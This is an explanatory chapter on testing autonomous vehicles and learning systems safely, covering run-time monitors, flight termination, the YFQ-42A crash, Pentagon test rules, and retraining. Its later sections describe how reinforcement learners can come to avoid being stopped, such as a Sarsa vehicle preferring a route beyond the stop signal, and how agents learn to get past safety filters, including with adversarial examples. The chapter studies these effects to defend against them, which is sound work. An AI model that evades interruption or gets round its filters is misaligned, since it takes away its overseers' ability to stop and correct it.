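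The crew deliberately flew through virtual boundaries to see whether the unit would send its termination command. Testing it on an aeroplane meant that the team got the equipment back, and the flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods. The unit ran the US Space Force's standard safety software and followed three kinds of rule:

- If the vehicle crosses its boundary, end the flight.
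- If the satellite-navigation signal is missing for too long, end the flight.
- If the vehicle passes through a set "gate", disable the termination function.

The unit passed every configured test, including a simulated loss of satellite navigation. Its status radio delivered more than 99.99 per cent of its data, and the few losses occurred when the aircraft banked and its body blocked the antenna.

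This is good evidence that the rules and the radio work together in flight. It is weaker evidence about a missile, which vibrates more and flies much faster. At 600 metres a second, a missile would travel three kilometres during a five-second wait for the navigation signal to return, so a delay that suits an aeroplane could be far too long. The gate rule also needs careful checking, because a false position could make the vehicle appear to have passed through the gate, and the unit would then disable itself while people still needed its protection.

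### Looking inside the neural network

TACE and the termination unit both monitor the vehicle's behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues' spacecraft framework adds a monitor that uses the neural network's internal signals to predict whether the network is about to perform badly. They call this monitor a watchdog, but it only raises an alarm, unlike TACE's watchdog, which takes control. They call the part that intervenes a "guardrail".

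The researchers tested the predictor, BetterNet, on data from a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. A neural network had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the Sun came so close to the target direction that the network turned the sensor away and missed its pointing goal. BetterNet's prediction had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, which would have given an operator nearly six minutes' warning.

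That is plenty of time to react, but the test was easy because the Sun moves predictably. A simple calculation of the angle between the Sun and the target could probably have given as much warning without any data from inside the network. The network's response was also correct, because it protected the sensor. An automatic response that treated every predicted drop in performance as a fault might have taken control from software that was operating safely.

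BetterNet also gives an outlier score, which rises when conditions differ from those in the simulations that engineers used to build the predictor. The score stayed low throughout. It would be more useful to know how it behaves in conditions nobody simulated, when a test team most needs a warning. Hobbs and colleagues left their guardrail results to later work, so the satellite test supports only the alarm so far.

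### What a monitor costs

The Department of Defense recommends run-time assurance in its 2025 guidebook and points readers to TACE, but it lists several drawbacks. Its most serious concern is that engineers struggle to define the boundary between safe and unsafe states and to check it quickly enough during a trial.

Drawing a boundary on a map is easier than working out whether an aircraft can still avoid crossing it. That depends on the aircraft's distance from it, speed, heading, bank angle, height and weight, and on the wind. With ten possible values for each of these seven quantities, there are ten million combinations, and simulating them at one per second would take nearly four months. Engineers usually simplify the problem by assuming the strongest wind and the heaviest load, which is safe but makes the monitor step in too early in ordinary conditions.

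Some limits can't be written as a formula. A monitor can't keep a car away from pedestrians unless something detects them first. In the Tempe crash, a monitor that relied on Uber's tracking of the woman the car hit would also have predicted her path wrongly.

Monitors also use computing power. If a monitor shares a processor with the tested software, it may slow that software down, and the team will then be testing something slightly different from the system that enters service. A separate processor avoids this but adds weight, wiring and another part that can fail. The team also has to decide what happens if the monitor crashes. It is usually better to have a switch hand control to the trusted controller whenever the monitor's heartbeat signal stops, provided that controller's action is safe at any point in the trial.

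The department warns that a monitor needs its own verification. Testers can feed it late data, wrong units and positions just inside and just outside each limit. Supporting a figure of 99.9 per cent reliability requires 2,995 approaches without a failure, which a simulator could complete in a little over eight hours at ten seconds per run. However, the result would cover only the kinds of approach the testers thought to include.

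The guidebook is less consistent about machine learning. It describes run-time assurance as a deterministic wrapper but also suggests that machine learning may help detect anomalies. A learned detector like BetterNet can give a useful early warning, but it is hard to verify for the same reasons as the software it monitors. A cautious team would let the detector raise alarms but use simple rules for the final decision to take control.

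### When the autopilot is at fault

An uncrewed YFQ-42A fighter crashed on 6 April 2026 just after taking off from an airport in the California desert owned by its maker, General Atomics. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, quoted a spokesman as saying that procedures and safeguards had "worked as intended". The company didn't specify which safeguards. The absence of injuries doesn't show that any automatic protection acted, because the ground may have been empty.

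General Atomics published *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* on 21 May 2026. After a joint review with the Air Force, the company attributed the crash to the newly designed autopilot's "miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" and changed the software. Flights had resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026).

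None of these accounts attributes the crash to machine learning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flying and is separate from the "AI pilot" that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing. The AI pilot chooses manoeuvres, and the flight software carries them out. The crash is therefore poor evidence about how safe learned software is, but it exposes a weakness in monitors that sit above the autopilot.

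An autopilot uses the aircraft's weight and balance to calculate how far to move the controls. For example, an aircraft that is 20 per cent heavier than its autopilot is set up for has to fly about 10 per cent faster to hold its height with its wings at the same angle to the airflow. If the centre of gravity is further back than the autopilot is set up for, the nose may rise much more than expected. A monitor might detect within a fraction of a second that the aircraft was responding wrongly, but the faulty autopilot would still have to recover it.

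A filter can have the same problem. It calculates the safe command from a model of how the machine responds, and if the model has the machine's weight wrong, the command may not be safe. If the filter took the weight from the autopilot, any error in that figure would affect both.

A second, simpler autopilot could help, and TACE's design includes backup guidance and control for the aircraft. The backup should get its weight and balance figures from a different source, or at least use settings that tolerate a wide range of loads. A parachute or an engine cut-off does not depend on the autopilot, but it may not have time to work just after take-off. An aircraft sinking at 20 metres a second from 100 metres reaches the ground in five seconds. Empty ground beyond the runway may be the only protection that works at that height, so the range should clear that ground before every take-off, however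 good the monitor is.

The Air Force presented the crash as support for its approach. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter programmes, told Defense One that the service was accepting risk in testing to avoid it in operations. This is reasonable as long as the risk falls on the aircraft and not on people. Helfrich also noted that the YFQ-44A, a competing aircraft built by Anduril, flew several times that week. Having two designs kept the wider programme going but did not make either aircraft safer.

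A team can also look for miscalculations on the ground. Before the satellite test, Hobbs and colleagues connected the flight processor to a simulated spacecraft. Ten such tests helped to reveal that the software calculated its pointing commands incorrectly and sent them too often for the satellite to settle between turns. A team with a new autopilot could similarly weigh the loaded aircraft, compare the result with the figure in the software and simulate take-offs with that figure deliberately wrong. It could then fly the autopilot on simple routes, with the AI pilot switched off, before any monitor has to depend on it.

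## What changes when the system under test can learn?

Tests of an autopilot or an AI pilot are evidence only about the version tested. When engineers change hand-written software, they can often read the change and work out which tests to repeat. Retraining a neural network may alter every value inside it, and nobody can read the new values the way they can read code.

How much changes depends on when the system learns. Engineers can train the model beforehand and freeze it for the trial, retrain it between trials, or let it keep learning while the machine is moving.

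A frozen model is the easiest to test. Hobbs and colleagues describe trained control networks as typically static and deterministic, so the same input always produces the same command. Good runs are therefore useful evidence about later runs in similar conditions. But the vehicle has to run the version the team tested. Engineers may compress a model to fit a smaller processor, for example. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of military AI, requires evaluators to consider how this affects the model.

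Teams often need to retrain a model between trials, because one that works in simulation may fail on the real machine. The new model may be better overall but worse at the one turn that keeps the machine inside the test range. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different models, and a team that loses the approved model's file may not be able to recreate it.

The third case is what the Department of Defense calls dynamic learning in its September 2025 guidebook. The department believes it is not yet widespread, and warns that test results give only a snapshot of such a system. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. On a test range, this change could make the vehicle leave a dirt road it had followed safely for weeks.

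New learning can also replace nearly all of a model's original training, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Skills for rare situations are especially vulnerable because the model doesn't practice them in everyday running. Turning back at the boundary may well be one of those skills, since a careful team seldom lets the vehicle get that close.

### Which evidence survives an update?

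| Evidence | Frozen model | Retrained between trials | Learning during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of a hard stop or tether | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Bench tests of an independent stop | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Setback distance | Holds | Holds if separate equipment caps the speed | Holds if separate equipment caps the speed |
| Tests of a monitor | Hold for the approaches tested | Need repeating with the new model's approaches | Need repeating throughout |
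| Operators' takeover times | Hold | Need checking, as the warning signs may differ | Need checking throughout |
| Hours without a failure | Add up | Start again | Describe versions that no longer exist |

Some limits that look physical depend partly on how the old software behaved. Suppose a team calculated a setback distance for 50 metres a second because the old model never flew faster. If the new model flies at 60, it travels 50 metres farther during a five-second delay, so the stop line is in the wrong place. A separate device that capped the speed at 50 would have kept the calculation valid.

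By the earlier calculation, resetting a count of 300 failure-free flying hours to zero cuts the permitted population density under the route to one hundredth.

After a network is retrained, even for a small correction, its test hours should be reset to zero unless the programme can justify carrying some over. A full reset would often be too harsh for hand-written code, because an engineer who changes the format of a log file can show that the steering code is untouched. It's much harder to show that retraining a network has left its steering unchanged.

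The team can recover some confidence quickly through regression testing, repeating old tests to see whether anything has got worse. Feeding the new model recorded inputs and comparing its commands with the old model's is a good start, but it doesn't show how small differences add up. A vehicle that heads one degree further left ends up about 52 metres off course after three kilometres. Hobbs and colleagues therefore emphasise closed-loop tests, in which each command changes what the model sees next.

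The hazard analysis also needs review after retraining. If the working group assumed that the network might command almost anything, its list of dangerous commands should still hold, but its list of causes may not. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied this kind of analysis to machine learning, and only two modelled the development process as well as operation. Yet a failure may originate in the training data, where nobody will find it by studying the vehicle on the range.

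### What do the American rules require?

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets policy for autonomy in weapons. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change must be suitably checked and tested to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Testers must also identify new operating states, and the Pentagon's head of operational testing can order extra tests for each one. If the system now moves between states differently, the whole system may need testing again.

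A weapon that has already passed the Pentagon's senior review must go through it again if its algorithms change so much that they fall outside the original approval. The changed weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding.

These rules leave many decisions to the working group. The retesting requirement applies only after initial operational testing, so it doesn't cover an update made between two early trials. The Department of Defense also excludes unarmed platforms from the directive. A search for new operating states works best on software with distinct modes, such as "search" and "return", but a retrained network may keep the same modes and behave differently in all of them.

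Manual 5000.101 deals more directly with learning. Test plans must specify when, how and how often models are trained, including during test events, and what regression testing follows. They must also track versions of the data and the model, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests. For systems in service, test organisations must support going back to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear.

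However, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, until test procedures mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also leaves fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to a later release. This gap is awkward because engineers use reinforcement learning to train controllers for aircraft and spacecraft.

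The January 2023 directive appears to be the current edition, since it is the latest in the document history kept by GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue. The debate over the definitions continued when Tan (2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A programme should check for new editions of both the directive and the manual before writing a test plan.

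### What does a vehicle learn from being stopped?

Stopping a frozen model has no effect on its later behaviour. If the model learns from the run, or engineers retrain it on the records, the stop becomes part of what it learns.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), examined this problem for reinforcement learning. They wanted a program that neither avoids nor seeks stops, and that keeps learning its task as if nobody would ever stop it again. Two well-known algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, give different results.

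Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step, Q-learning updates the estimate like this:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α is the learning rate and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The "max" selects the best action available next, whether or not the vehicle takes it. Sarsa uses the action a′ that the vehicle actually takes next:

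$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right]$$

If someone stops the vehicle, a′ is the stop.

Suppose, for illustration, that a vehicle earns ten points for finishing a job by driving close to the boundary, and that a safety officer stops it there on half its runs. A stopped run earns nothing. With a discount of 0.9, the boundary route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points to a vehicle that nobody stops. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the estimate is already 9, one stop changes it as follows:

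$$\text{Q-learning: } 0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times (0.9 \times 10) = 9$$

$$\text{Sarsa: } 0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times (0.9 \times 0) = 8.1$$

Over many runs, Sarsa's estimate settles around 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.5. The vehicle also has two slower routes, one of which passes behind a hill that blocks the officer's stop command.

| Route | Points for finishing | Runs stopped | Value under Q-learning | Value under Sarsa |
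|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the boundary | 10 | Half | 9 | 4.5 |
| Behind the hill | 8 | None | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Through the middle | 7 | None | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The Sarsa vehicle ends up taking the route behind the hill, where the stop command can't reach it, because that route earned more. Nobody programmed it to evade the officer, and it needs no concept of being stopped. A receiver that halts the vehicle when it loses a heartbeat signal would remove the advantage, because the vehicle would stop behind the hill on every run. The middle route would then score best.

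Q-learning avoids this problem but keeps sending the vehicle to the boundary. In 1,000 runs, the officer would have to stop it about 500 times. If the stop fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one failure in those runs is about 39 per cent. A "safely interruptible" program can therefore still be unsafe near a boundary. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already given the program the right rewards, so if the boundary matters, the rewards should reflect it.

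### What the theorem assumes

Orseau and Armstrong prove that the effect of stops on Q-learning's choices eventually disappears, under these conditions:

- The vehicle faces a finite number of situations and can get from any one to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
- For each action in each situation, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not. A rate of 1/n on the nth attempt qualifies, whereas the fixed rate of 0.1 in the example does not.
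- The vehicle tries every action in every situation infinitely often, while its random exploration gradually fades.
- A stop request may fail to take effect at first, but the chance that it works rises towards certainty.

A real vehicle breaks the first condition if it can wreck itself, since no action leads back from a wreck. The last condition is even harder for a range to accept. If a stop always works in some place, the vehicle never finds out what would have happened there, and may never learn the best action. One schedule that satisfies the theorem gives a stop request this chance of taking effect on the nth visit to a place:

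$$\theta = 1 - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With c = 1, a stop on the 100th visit would still have a one in ten chance of failing. If the officer pressed the button on every visit, about 19 of the first 100 stops would fail. A smaller c means fewer failures but less exploration. No safety board should accept an emergency stop designed to ignore some button presses, so this sort of learning should be done in a simulator.

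Sarsa needs a small change to gain the same property. When someone stops the vehicle, the "Safe Sarsa" update uses, instead of the stop, an action that the program would have chosen. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributes the original difference to whether an algorithm is off-policy, or able to learn about one way of behaving while following another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this division doesn't reliably predict the result. The important point is whether the update uses the imposed action, so a working group should ask the developers about that.

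The proofs also cover only a narrow set of algorithms, which store a separate estimate for every situation and action. Hobbs and colleagues mention a different kind for training vehicle controllers, Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that adjusts the program's behaviour directly. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible by default, but a simple modification can sometimes make them so.

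Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every stopped run from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose a vehicle takes the boundary route 100 times and an officer stops it 20 times because it is drifting outwards. If the team deletes those 20 runs, the route looks perfectly safe in the remaining 80.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes switching a stopped robot's software to a simulated world, where it keeps working and earning rewards. This could keep the software from treating the stop as a loss of reward, but it would still issue commands, so the motors must have no power. The team would also have to reset the software to match the robot's real position before restarting the robot.

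### Training with a safety filter

A safety filter raises the same problem repeatedly, because it may correct the software many times in a single run. Developers have good reason to train with a filter, since a robot that learns by trial and error can damage itself without one. But if the filter always corrects bad commands before they have consequences, the software may not learn to avoid giving them.

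Two programs might each drive a vehicle fitted with the earlier filter, which slows it near a wall. One program learns to slow down by itself. The other commands 20 metres a second all the way, and the filter reduces it. Both finish every run safely, and their recorded positions and speeds may look much the same, but without the filter the second program would drive into the wall at 20 metres a second.

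Langlois and Everitt's analysis shows that a system's response to a filter depends on how the system learns. Q-learning tends towards the behaviour that would be best without the filter, but only if it can try the relevant actions. A filter that always blocks an action prevents this, as does a perfect stop. Sarsa learns to avoid situations in which future corrections would reduce its reward. Methods that search for the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, can also learn to shape their commands to get past the filter. Experiments with these kinds of algorithm were consistent with the theory.

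Langlois and Everitt cite earlier work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a filter that was itself a learned model. The agent used adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a model's weak points. This is another good reason to build the final safeguard from simple rules.

Subtracting points for every correction favors safe commands during training, but it also favors unsafe commands that the filter misses, so the team still has to check what the program learned. The most direct check is to freeze the model, switch off the filter in a simulator and count how often the vehicle breaks a limit. If it does so often, the filter is providing most of the safety and has to stay in the finished system. Removing the filter from the real vehicle is as big a change as retraining the model and should get the same review.

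### What can a working group require?

Most of these problems become manageable if the team always knows which version is running. A working group could write the following rules into the safety plan:

1. The test conductor shall start a run only if the model's checksum matches that of the approved version. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does.
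2. The developers shall record the data, settings and reason behind every new version, and keep the last approved version ready to load.
3. The test engineers shall log every stop and filter correction, including what triggered it, the command the software requested and the command the machine carried out.
4. The developers shall not train on runs that contain a stop or correction until the working group has agreed how to treat them.
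5. After an update, the test conductor shall return to the limits used for the first runs, and relax them only after the team has repeated the agreed tests.

After a return to an old version of the model, the evidence gathered for that version applies only if the rest of the vehicle is unchanged. A new camera or autopilot may produce inputs that the old model never received.

The fifth rule can stall a trial. If the build-up takes two weeks and a new model arrives every week, the trial never completes it. The developers could combine several improvements into one monthly update, or try new versions in simulation and bring only the best to the range. Either is better than shortening the build-up to fit the schedule.

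Freezing the model is harder to justify when the finished system is meant to learn in service, because a trial of frozen versions doesn't test the learning. The team could let the vehicle learn for an hour inside the tightest limits, then freeze a copy and put it through the same tests as the previous copy. This would show whether learning is making the vehicle better or worse at staying inside its limits. While the vehicle is learning, the range should rely on empty ground and a stop that the software can't change, not on the vehicle's past good behaviour.
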